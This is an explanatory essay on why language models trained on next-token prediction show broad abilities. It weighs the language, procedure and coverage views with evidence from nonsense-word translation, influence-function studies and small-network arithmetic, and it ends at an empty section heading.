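# Where the broad abilities of language models come from

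## What is general about language models, and what needs explaining

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. People use them to translate, write software, answer questions about tax or chemistry and, lately, prove theorems, although nobody programmed a separate module for each task. Researchers disagree about where this breadth comes from, and part of the disagreement is over what "general" means.

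### Training on the next token

A new model is a network of random numbers, its *weights*. Developers feed it a text of *n* tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and adjust the weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so L is also minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Developers often quote *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss.

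The formula doesn't refer to truth, grammar or any task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, describes a document as a set of labels, where each token labels the context before it. If a document contains "2+2=5", that is one wrong label among thousands of right ones. For this reason, the team left most of its machine-written mathematics solutions unchecked and filtered only for defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops.

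The training text is mostly prose, with a good deal of code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.89% program code and 2.56% mathematical web pages, with papers in LaTeX and encyclopedias making up the rest. The team raised the share of code above its natural level by using it about three times over, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) likewise reports giving code, mathematics and science far more than their natural share. About 10 trillion tokens of the training text in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote them, and nearly 17% of the corpus consists of problems solved with the reasoning spelled out. No such breakdown exists for the best-known commercial models. Their makers usually disclose a cutoff date and perhaps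 a size, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, so claims about what text those models were trained on rest largely on inference.

This long first phase is *pretraining*. *Post-training* follows and is much shorter, taking about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent on their larger model. They trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They also used the same pretrained model to make a second version that answers without writing out its reasoning.

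*In-context learning* means that a trained model picks up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, night:", a model will very probably continue with "nuit". The examples are part of the text that the formula above conditions on, so they change which next token is likely.

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes between the question and its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked reasoning, or merely asked for it. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to write such text without the request. One plausible reason it helps is mechanical. Every token written becomes context for the next, so the model can predict "21" from "3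 * 7 =" instead of straight from the question. (Whether the text reports what actually led to the answer is a separate and contested matter.)

### One objective, many abilities

As of December 2026, open models such as the flagship K2-Horizon model can repair software in real repositories, search the web and handle office files, though *K2-Horizon* reports that a gap remains in expert-level science. Closed models have gone further. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in one attempt.

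Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of the broad ability of language models comes from next-token prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that later techniques mainly harness what training one predictor on a very large corpus has already produced. The K2 flagship gives this some support. It was pretrained, then trained more briefly with the same objective on more carefully chosen text. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME (an American school mathematics competition), 93.8% on a set of small programming tasks and 89.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. But the chosen text included instructions, conversations and records of models at work, so the model had seen more than the open web.

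Other evidence suggests that the later phases account for a large share of the improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models while holding the perplexity of their pretrained versions constant. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in progress to the months when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning text and more computing power per answer. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to attribute the speed-up to any one of them.

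Language models are still getting better at prediction, and quickly. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its pretrained models on code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a decline of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. But a model's loss does not fully determine what it can do at a given moment. The 3.7-billion-weight K2 model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint, with no corresponding jump in loss, and had recovered by the next.

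So the puzzle is why lowering a single number, one that refers to no task, should produce skill at so many tasks.

### Breadth, transfer and novelty

"General" can mean at least three things here. *Breadth* is doing many kinds of task. *Transfer* is carrying skill from one task to another, as when training on code makes a model better at logic puzzles. *Novelty* is producing results that were not in the training data.

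*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives the cleanest definition of generality. It proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence, since no one has a stable definition of intelligence. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, and let f(t) be the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. Generality is the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn from Q, which is the average score over the tasks one cares about. A footnote distinguishes this from generalisation in the sense of learning theory.

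The definition is useful, but it also shows how little an average can establish. In Dhar and colleagues' derivation, the error of the estimate contains a term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, however many questions each task has. Ten thousand questions on three subjects are therefore poor evidence of breadth. Their final theorem drops this term, which seems unwarranted unless the model does equally well on every task. They also concede that two models with the same average can fail in quite different places, so they add a curve of success against difficulty.

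Even together, the average and the curve describe a model's results but don't show how it gets them. A robot that plays handball, badminton and polo could reach the same average with a representation that transfers across all three games or with three unconnected controllers and a switch. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds such a robot by optimising its average performance. They credit it with a transferable representation, but optimising the average doesn't guarantee one.

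Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that a single neural network can do two tasks while sharing nothing between them. Such a network can be built by putting a network that is good at one task beside a network that is good at the other, and adding a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. Large models have room for this arrangement, and Chemla and Nefdt saw very little argument that could rule it out. To show transfer, an experimenter has to train a model on one task and test whether it improves at another.

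Benchmarks have a second weakness as evidence. Developers keep and refine the models that score well, so the benchmark becomes another objective alongside the loss; Chemla and Nefdt compare this to natural selection. A good score is therefore less surprising than it looks. It also doesn't show that a model can answer new questions, because the benchmark's questions may have been in the training text. The K2 Team removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with its benchmarks, but *K2-Horizon* states that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

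A system can handle new situations without having broad abilities. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s used brute-force search to find good moves in positions no one had ever played, but it could only play chess.

### One sum, three explanations

A simple example shows why we can learn so little from a right answer about how a model reached it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-weight model from Cohere to work out (7 - 4) * 7, thinking step by step. The model wrote 7 - 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21, and gave 21 as its answer.

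The model could have recalled the answer if this exact sum, worked out, was in its training text. This is plausible, since in a partial search of the training documents, Ruis and colleagues found the answers to individual steps for 13 of their 20 arithmetic questions, and a complete answer for one.

The model may instead have learned the usual layout of a worked sum (brackets first, then multiplication) and filled the gaps with numbers that tend to occur near the ones in the question. "7 - 4 =" is followed by 3 so often that the likely number is also the correct one.

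The remaining possibility is that the network contains a procedure that computes a difference, stores it and multiplies it, whatever the numbers are.

On this one line the three mechanisms can give high probability to the same tokens. They would then have the same loss and earn the same mark. They come apart only where the likely number and the right number differ, and an experimenter can construct such cases at will:

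| Question | Recall of the stored sum | Template with likely numbers | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 - 4) * 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 7 - (4 * 7) | 21, or a guess | 21 or 28 would be tempting | -21 |
| (8317 - 4652) * 739 | a guess | correct layout, wrong digits | 2708435 |
| (7 - 4) * 7, where "-" now means "add" | 21 | 21 | 77 |

No single row is decisive. A model that fails the third may have a procedure but make mistakes in carrying it out, as people do in long multiplication. The pattern of errors is better evidence. If the model relies on recall, its accuracy should be higher for sums that occur more often in the training text. If it uses a procedure, it should make more errors on sums that take more steps, but no more on rare numbers than on common ones of the same length. A network might also combine the two, as people do when they recall the times table during long multiplication.

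Ruis and colleagues ran a modest version of such a test when they chose their questions. They kept only problem types on which the model answered at least 80 of 100 examples correctly. This is evidence against pure recall of whole sums, but much weaker evidence against the use of a template, since the numbers were small. On linear equations, their larger model reached 80% only after they restricted the problems to those with positive solutions. A procedure that worked for any numbers should not depend on the sign of the solution, though a procedure that merely handled minus signs badly would produce the same difference in accuracy.

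### Where the explanations part

On *the language view*, broad ability is possible because language and code already contain regularities by which earlier parts of a text predict later ones, and the model learns to continue them. On *the procedure view*, the model learns general procedures in training and applies them to new cases. On *the coverage view*, the model's abilities are broad because its training data covers so much that few tasks are new, and people mistake fluent output for general reasoning.

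Researchers still disagree about whether language models reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would.

The views differ on whether the training data must be language, and on whether a skill persists when the wording, format or length changes. They also differ on whether a reader can check an answer by checking the chain of thought, and on whether hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods presented as fact, show that a model lacks procedures or only facts. Other disagreements are over whether training on one task improves performance on others, and how strongly it counts against retrieval when a model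 produces a proof that was in none of its training text.

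## The view that the generality lies in language and code

In the 1950s two linguists, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain, proposed studying what words mean by looking at where they occur. One of Harris's examples was "oculist" and "eye-doctor". In a large enough collection of English, the two occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Harris took the difference in surroundings as a guide to the difference in meaning. This idea is called the *distributional hypothesis*, and Firth summarized it as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The language view extends it from words to everything else people write, since arguments, recipes and proofs also occur in characteristic surroundings.

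Noam Chomsky thought that grammar could never be derived from statistics about which words occur together. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. In 1957 presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would rule out both. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) traces a whole school of linguistics to this argument. But the argument assumes that a model can only count strings it has seen. A model that has learned that "green" occurs where other adjectives occur, and "ideas" where other nouns do, can give a sensible probability to a sentence nobody has written before.

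Testing whether models have learned grammar is difficult, because rare words lower a sentence's probability as much as bad grammar does. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical sentence is 64 times more likely. Experimenters therefore compare sentences that differ by a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the right verb the higher probability in all but a few sentences of this kind. People asked to supply the verb get it right about 85% of the time.

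### A corpus that continues itself

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz takes this view almost to its limit in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script, with no bilingual text. Then someone produces an algorithm that correctly derives the right side of each tablet from the left. The script is "self-predicting", but its meaning is still unknown. Barenholtz thinks language models have shown that our own writing is like this. A model stores each word as a position relative to other words ("red" is near "orange", "firetruck" and "stop") and nothing about how red looks. It learns to produce language from these relations alone.

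This view is indisputably right that the text contains regularities. If the tablets held letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 26, no algorithm could get its perplexity on unseen tablets below 26, however large the network or long the training. Language models predict unseen text far better than chance, which would be impossible if the text had no regularities.

Barenholtz also makes two stronger claims. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion 1 with Elan Barenholtz*, he says that language "just continues itself" and needs no model of the world. In replies to critics, he argues that human speech works the same way. He reasons that if people produced language from rules of syntax, or by referring to things, it would be extremely surprising that text alone contains enough to generate more text.

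It doesn't seem so surprising, because people who follow a grammar and talk about a shared world will leave traces of both in what they write. Similarly, someone who logs the trains at a station for a year can predict tomorrow's arrivals without knowing that a timetable exists, because the timetable makes the arrivals regular. The first of the stronger claims also has a gap. Even if a model gets only text, it doesn't follow that the model contains only facts about text. The most efficient way to predict the written record of a chess game may be to keep track of the board.

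John Bishop, a reader who replied under the essay, raised a different objection. Following the Oxford linguist Roy Harris (not the Harris of the distributional hypothesis), he argued that Barenholtz has found the structure of an archive, whereas language itself is something that people with bodies do together in particular situations. Bishop may well be right about language, but an archive is enough to explain what models can do, since developers train them on an archive.

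### Text with the words taken out

The best evidence for how much meaning the arrangement of words can convey comes from Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) in ordinary passages with invented strings chosen at random, but kept the word order, the numbers, endings such as -ed and -ing, and function words such as "the", "if" and "over". Then they asked chat models to translate the result into English.

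One passage began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly rendered it as an explanation of how federal law in the United States overrides conflicting state law. But it gave warnings on cigarettes as the example, while the original described a Massachusetts law on hearing-aid labels. The original came from a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that no model they tried ever mentioned hearing aids, which suggests that the models reconstructed the passage rather than recalling all of it.

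They then made the task harder by replacing every content word with BLANK, so that a reader could no longer tell which gaps held the same word. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the doctrine. It chose cigarettes again, and this time it also named Massachusetts, which lost a Supreme Court case in 2001 over its limits on tobacco advertising. The blanks don't indicate a particular state, so the name must have come from memory of this passage or something similar. The model's reconstruction therefore probably included some recall.

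Recall explains the next example much less well. It is an ESPN article on an American football trade, tested on the day it appeared. A few phrases show what survived.

| Original | With invented words | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| with the Dolphins | with the Phlal | with the Eagles |
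| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |
| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |

The numbers are strong clues. Few subjects would put 88 and 884 in the same sentence, and once the topic is football, "$12 proose" has to be money and "thilm" is probably a contract. Gemini recovered the type of thing in each gap much better than the particular thing. For example, it turned years of mediocrity into years of growth. Both fit the grammar and the subject, but the argument should have ruled out "growth", since the writer was warning readers not to be carried away by one good season.

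The third example is a Reddit post, only days old, by someone who had eaten *ontbijtspek* (a Dutch bacon) from a packet and wanted to know whether it was safe raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a worried question about MSG in a Chinese grocery, and "English and Dutch" became "Google and Wikipedia". The translation got the situation right but almost every detail wrong. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then restored one word, changing "in the Splud" to "in the Netherlands". The model now wrote about *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked meat shelved with the sandwich meats, which the writer and a partner had each tried before reading the label. The researchers count beef in place of pork as the only substantive error left. That is slightly generous, because the translation also omits the original packet's instruction to heat the contents thoroughly.

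In a shorter example, the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean nearly anything in isolation. When it appeared in a paragraph of equally strange sentences from an unpublished text, models read it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this with *construction grammar*, the theory that speakers learn a large stock of patterns, from fixed idioms to bare frames such as subject, verb, object, object. Each frame leaves many meanings open, but few sets of meanings fit every frame in a paragraph and make sense together. They also tested 150 longer passages from fiction, podcasts and scripts, scored with a rough measure of similarity, but have not yet published the full results. The three examples therefore show that models can recover meaning this way, but not how often they do.

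Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas hold that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, including human intelligence, whereas people who say that models merely match patterns usually mean it as a criticism. They point out that adults who can correctly define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. On their account, people manage rigorous mathematics with the help of notations, diagrams and language itself, which extend a pattern-matching mind.

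These results support the language view about as strongly as its defenders could hope. A frame of function words, plus a few numbers or one place name, reveals a surprising amount about what the other words mean. But finding one set of meanings that fits dozens of frames at once is a demanding computation, and it works on texts that were not in the model's training data. A defender of the procedure view could reasonably call that a general procedure.

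### Modelling the corpus and not the speaker

Training might have given models the capacities that people used when they wrote the corpus, or models might capture the corpus by other means, without anything like human linguistic machinery. Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defends the second option in *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025). His argument depends on the *format* in which a system holds information. A set has no order, a list has exactly one, and a tree or a graph has more structure than a list. Klein takes it as established in cognitive science that people need trees or graphs for grammar. He argues that *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all language models, hold information with no more structure than a list.

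The evidence is a mathematical property of these networks. At each layer, a transformer that generates text lets every position draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. Write X for a sequence of tokens, X[n] for its first n tokens and T for the whole network. Then

T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n]

What the network computes for the first n tokens stays the same when more tokens follow. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun, but only the later words settle which it is. Klein argues that a person can go back and revise the reading of "fish", but the transformer can't attach later information to the earlier position, which a system that built a tree would need to do.

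This is the weakest step. When the network reaches "giant", it can still draw on "fish", and the vector at the later position could hold the corrected reading of the whole sentence. Klein concedes that a tree can survive this way if each position carries the structure of everything so far, but says he sees no obvious mechanism for this in transformers. That is weak evidence that training could not find one. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which networks handle nested clauses, which are a standard reason for thinking that people need trees. Klein's demonstrations come from the first GPT, and he archived the paper in 2025 as a draft he was "not entirely happy with", though he stands by the general argument.

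His positive proposal doesn't depend on that step. A *finite automaton* is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. For example, an automaton with two states might go to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1. It takes a million steps to process a million symbols, but replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B gives the same list of states in one parallel step. Klein builds on 2022 work by Liu and colleagues, who call this a *shortcut*. They showed that shortcuts exist for a great many automata and that transformers are well suited to learning them. Klein suggests that a language model uses shortcuts to compute the states of some automaton that could have generated the corpus. Many different automata could have generated it, and the one the model tracks need not resemble anything in a human head.

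If the proposal is right, language models should find tasks such as reversing a string hard, because automata of this kind have no memory beyond their current state. Klein notes that many models do struggle with palindromes. A chain of thought eases this limit by serving as a memory.

Klein doesn't think his view belittles models. He borrows the phrase "discourse machine" from Stephen Owen, a scholar of Chinese literature, who used it for the rules by which a classical Chinese author would amplify an opening statement in expected ways. Klein thinks all language is partly like this. People write a good deal of predictable text, such as an email about the late delivery of classroom microphones, without deep understanding. In his view, models have learned to run the same discourse machine by other means, much as butterflies, hummingbirds and the honey possum evolved long tongues separately.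 Just as a biologist looks at the flowers to explain the tongues, Klein looks at the corpus to explain the fluency that people and models share.

### Libraries, markets and borrowed minds

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from social science in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They compare models to writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have recorded, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense and reorganise what others know. A price, for example, compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number that a buyer can use without knowing those facts. Similarly, a language model makes a lossy summary of a large body of text and lets people carry out new operations on it, such as turning ornate prose into plain prose. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job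 application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains the mechanism in more detail in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes a prompt as a condition and the answer as a sample from the text likely to follow it. Most prompts never occurred in the corpus, so the model has to *smooth*, or treat different-looking contexts as similar and pool what followed them. In his account, this is how models have picked up nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which is private and dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. He argues that models supply intellect and denies that they reason or plan at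 all.

Holders of the language view disagree about how far language models resemble card catalogues. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that the comparison fails because a language model can diagnose a patient or translate a letter and a catalogue can't. Farrell and colleagues partly allow for this, since in their account models reorganise information as well as store it. But Farrell and Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that training for good average performance makes models more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones, so they should do badly on anything "genuinely novel". The solution of the unit distance problem, in the same month that they published, counts against that prediction.

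If the broad abilities of language models come mainly from the training corpus, we still need to explain why text produces them so much better than other recordings of the world. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, noted that language models had far more practical effect than video models, even though the internet holds abundant text and video, and developers can train a model to predict the next frame much as they train one to predict the next token.

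Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, argues in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that language models can copy some of people's mental representations without having whatever allowed people to form them. A video model has to learn how the world behaves from raw recordings, while a language model gets text in which people have already done that work. Levine describes training on text as an incredibly indirect way of scanning human brains. On this explanation, a simple learning algorithm can produce human-like results without resembling the algorithm the brain uses.

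Levine and Klein both credit the data but disagree about what the model learns from it. Levine sees the text as a trace of human thinking and holds that the model ends up with a crude copy of that thinking. Klein holds that training produces a good model of the text, from which we can learn little about the thinker.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild gives a reason that doesn't require taking sides between them. His *Language and Thought* (2024) argues that language makes general inference computationally tractable because it leaves out so much. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, and nearly all the extra bits describe things like the thief's coat and the light on the pavement. A model that predicts video has to use capacity on those details, while one that predicts text works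 with a medium people have shaped to convey what they care about. Compactness alone isn't sufficient. Language can also describe almost anything, whereas chess notation is compact but can describe only chess.

Rothschild says a video model trained without any language would prove him wrong if its continuations showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and what people want. So would a system without language that learned new video games as fast as people do. In September 2024 he knew of neither. A video generator that relies on an internal language model, as he says OpenAI's Sora did, would not count against his view.

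### What code adds

The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper counts computer code as part of human language. People write code for a purpose, and it has formulas and conventions like other text. It also has properties that prose has only loosely, as a few lines of Python show.

```
total = 0
for price in [3, 4, 5]:
    if price > 3:
        total = total + price
print(total)
```

Code makes the order of events explicit. The word "for" starts a repetition and "if" determines what happens on each round, so no reader has to guess, as one might with "add up the dearer ones". Indentation makes nesting explicit too, by showing which lines belong inside which. The consequences are also exact. This program prints 9. Indenting the last line by four spaces makes it print 0, 4 and 9, while changing only ">" to ">=" makes it print 12.

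Code also resembles the nonsense-word experiments. A programmer can rename "total" and "price" to "phlaint" and "strith" without changing what the program does. To predict such text well, a learner has to follow the role a name plays in the program rather than rely on the words it usually appears with. That habit is useful for a general learner, but experiments are needed to show whether training on code improves other skills.

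The language view also has difficulty with exact consequences, such as a program's output. Many documents contain a program together with its output, so the rule that leads from one to the other is, in a sense, in the corpus. But that rule is the procedure for running programs, and a model that could predict the output of arbitrary new programs would have learned it. There would then be little difference between saying that the ability lies in the code and saying that it lies in the model.

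### The same text and a weaker learner

The main difficulty for this view is the history of the field. Structure in a corpus doesn't determine what a learner will do with it, and people built statistical models of text for decades with modest results. Futrell and Mahowald recall that in the 1990s and after, such methods seemed unable to get much beyond counting words and phrases. In 2011, when English was just as structured as it is now, a leading neural network produced lines about "consistent street forests", and its makers called it a surprisingly good language model. The comparison is imperfect because the 2011 network had far less text and computing power than today's models, but nobody thinks more text alone would have rescued the counting methods.

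With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token contexts, about a million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's training text. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any corpus, and the gap grows without limit as contexts get longer. A model that only counts can't make a prediction for a context it hasn't seen. To make one, a learner has to treat some of the contexts it has seen as similar to the new one, and the corpus doesn't specify which ones are. Shalizi calls this step "smoothing", and it may be most of the achievement.

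In reply, Farrell and colleagues write that the algorithms, though powerful, "are not really the key to the models' success", which rests on libraries, the Web and the labour of many people. Klein adds that transformers did better than earlier networks because they have less structure built in. Recurrent networks are designed to read words in sequence, and image networks are designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related. A transformer has few such constraints, so the structure it ends up with has to come from its training data. Some linguists dismiss language models on the grounds that a neural network can approximate any pattern, much as Ptolemy's epicycles could fit any planetary path, so its success with English is uninformative about English. This argument also supports the view, because if a network could fit anything, the particular abilities it acquires must be due to the data it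 was given to fit.

The reply is sound but incomplete. A flexible learner still has to generalise in one way rather than another from the same finite text, and flexibility doesn't explain why it so often picks a useful way. Shalizi is still amazed that *Markov models*, which choose each next token from a limited stretch of preceding text, can do all this, and he isn't convinced that neural networks are essential to it. He would like someone to give the same resources to an entirely different learner, Lempel-Ziv. This is the family of methods behind zip files, which compress a text by pointing back to strings that have occurred before. If it came close to a transformer, most of the credit would go to the text. Shalizi accepts that it might do worse, and thinks the way it failed would be instructive. If it did about as well as a transformer on job application letters but failed on new arithmetic,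 that would show fairly precisely what the text can't supply by itself.

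## The view that models learn general procedures

Text records the results of things people did before they wrote. An accountant adds up a column and then types the total, and a chess player studies the board and then writes down a move. A program that reliably predicts the total or the move seems to need some equivalent of adding the numbers or studying the board. This argument from prediction is the main reason to think that models learn procedures, and it attributes more of a model's abilities to the learner than the language view does.

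Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a model that predicts text well must have understood whatever in the world produced that text. People's thoughts and feelings shape what they write, so he expected a good predictor to deduce those too. He also thought such a predictor could work out what an imaginary person wiser than any real author would write, and so go beyond the people it learned from.

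The mathematics of the loss supports part of this. If the training text follows a probability distribution P and the model assigns probabilities Q, the expected loss is

E[L] = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when Q equals P. A perfect predictor therefore assigns each continuation the same probability as the writers' procedures do. But quite different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, and no real model reaches zero divergence.

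A shortcut that is not perfect can still be almost as good as a procedure. Suppose the two differ on one token in a million, where the shortcut gives the right token a probability of 1% and the procedure gives it 99%. Learning the procedure would lower the average loss by only 0.0000046 per token. But a procedure may take up much less of the network. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers and 810 billion sums of two six-digit numbers, and one short rule covers them all. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect procedures where exceptions are common and tables of answers would be huge, and shortcuts elsewhere. Sutskever and Patel discussed why people generalise better than models when they spoke again in November 2025.

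Networks can certainly learn exact procedures. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on addition that wraps round to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock. It soon got every training example right but failed on new sums. Much later in training, its errors on new sums suddenly fell to almost nothing. Nanda and colleagues found that the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles with identities from trigonometry, such as

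cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. But it was trained on only one kind of sum, whereas a language model's training text mixes sums with everything else.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The sum (7 - 4) * 7 comes from a study by Ruis and colleagues, which is the most direct attempt to find out what training text a language model draws on when it reasons. The ideal experiment would delete one document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models' answers. Doing this for millions of documents would be too expensive, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the outcome with *influence functions*, a statistical technique.

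Imagine giving one training document x a little extra weight, ε, in the loss. Training would then arrive at slightly different network weights θ. The influence of x on θ is the rate at which θ changes as ε moves away from 0. From this one can calculate the influence of x on anything that depends on θ, such as f, the log-probability of the model's answer to a question:

I(x) = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

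The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and with the minus sign it gives the direction to move the weights to make the document more likely. H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse makes the move larger where the loss is flat and smaller where it curves sharply. ∇f(θ) measures how the answer's log-probability changes as the weights move. A document therefore scores highly if making it more likely also makes the answer more likely.

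For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation. It treats the layers as independent and leaves out *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. To check the method, they removed high-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

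Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Half the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from across the pretraining data and scored each document's influence on each complete answer, including the chain of thought.

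For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions (such as when the Beinecke Library opened), the figure was 30%. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, even though many of the arithmetic steps occurred elsewhere in the sample.

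The influential documents for reasoning questions often contained methods instead. One was a JavaScript function that computes a slope as (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1), and another was a multiple-choice geometry question with the same formula. Documents like these were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

Documents that raised the probability of one slope answer also tended to raise the probability of others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues report very small p-values, but these aren't very informative because, with 5 million documents, a correlation of about 0.0025 would pass their threshold. More persuasive evidence comes from their control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. For these, the correlation mostly disappeared.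 Shared formatting still seems to explain some of the correlation.

Code was also over-represented among the most influential documents. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code about twice as often. Code was similarly over-represented among the documents that made answers *less* likely, so finding out whether it helps overall requires controlled training experiments.

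These results are strong evidence against recall of finished answers, at least on these questions. Templates are again harder to rule out, because a model that had learned only the usual layout of a slope calculation would have learned it from documents that calculate slopes, and those documents would score high too. The decisive documents may also have been outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the top documents were clearly relevant and a model hardly needs rare documents to learn to subtract small numbers. They didn't examine the post-training data.

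Influence carried over only within a task, which is the most important limit for the question of generality. Documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with linear equations. This is what one would expect if the models had learned many particular methods rather than a single ability to reason.

### A board, a law of gravity and a street map

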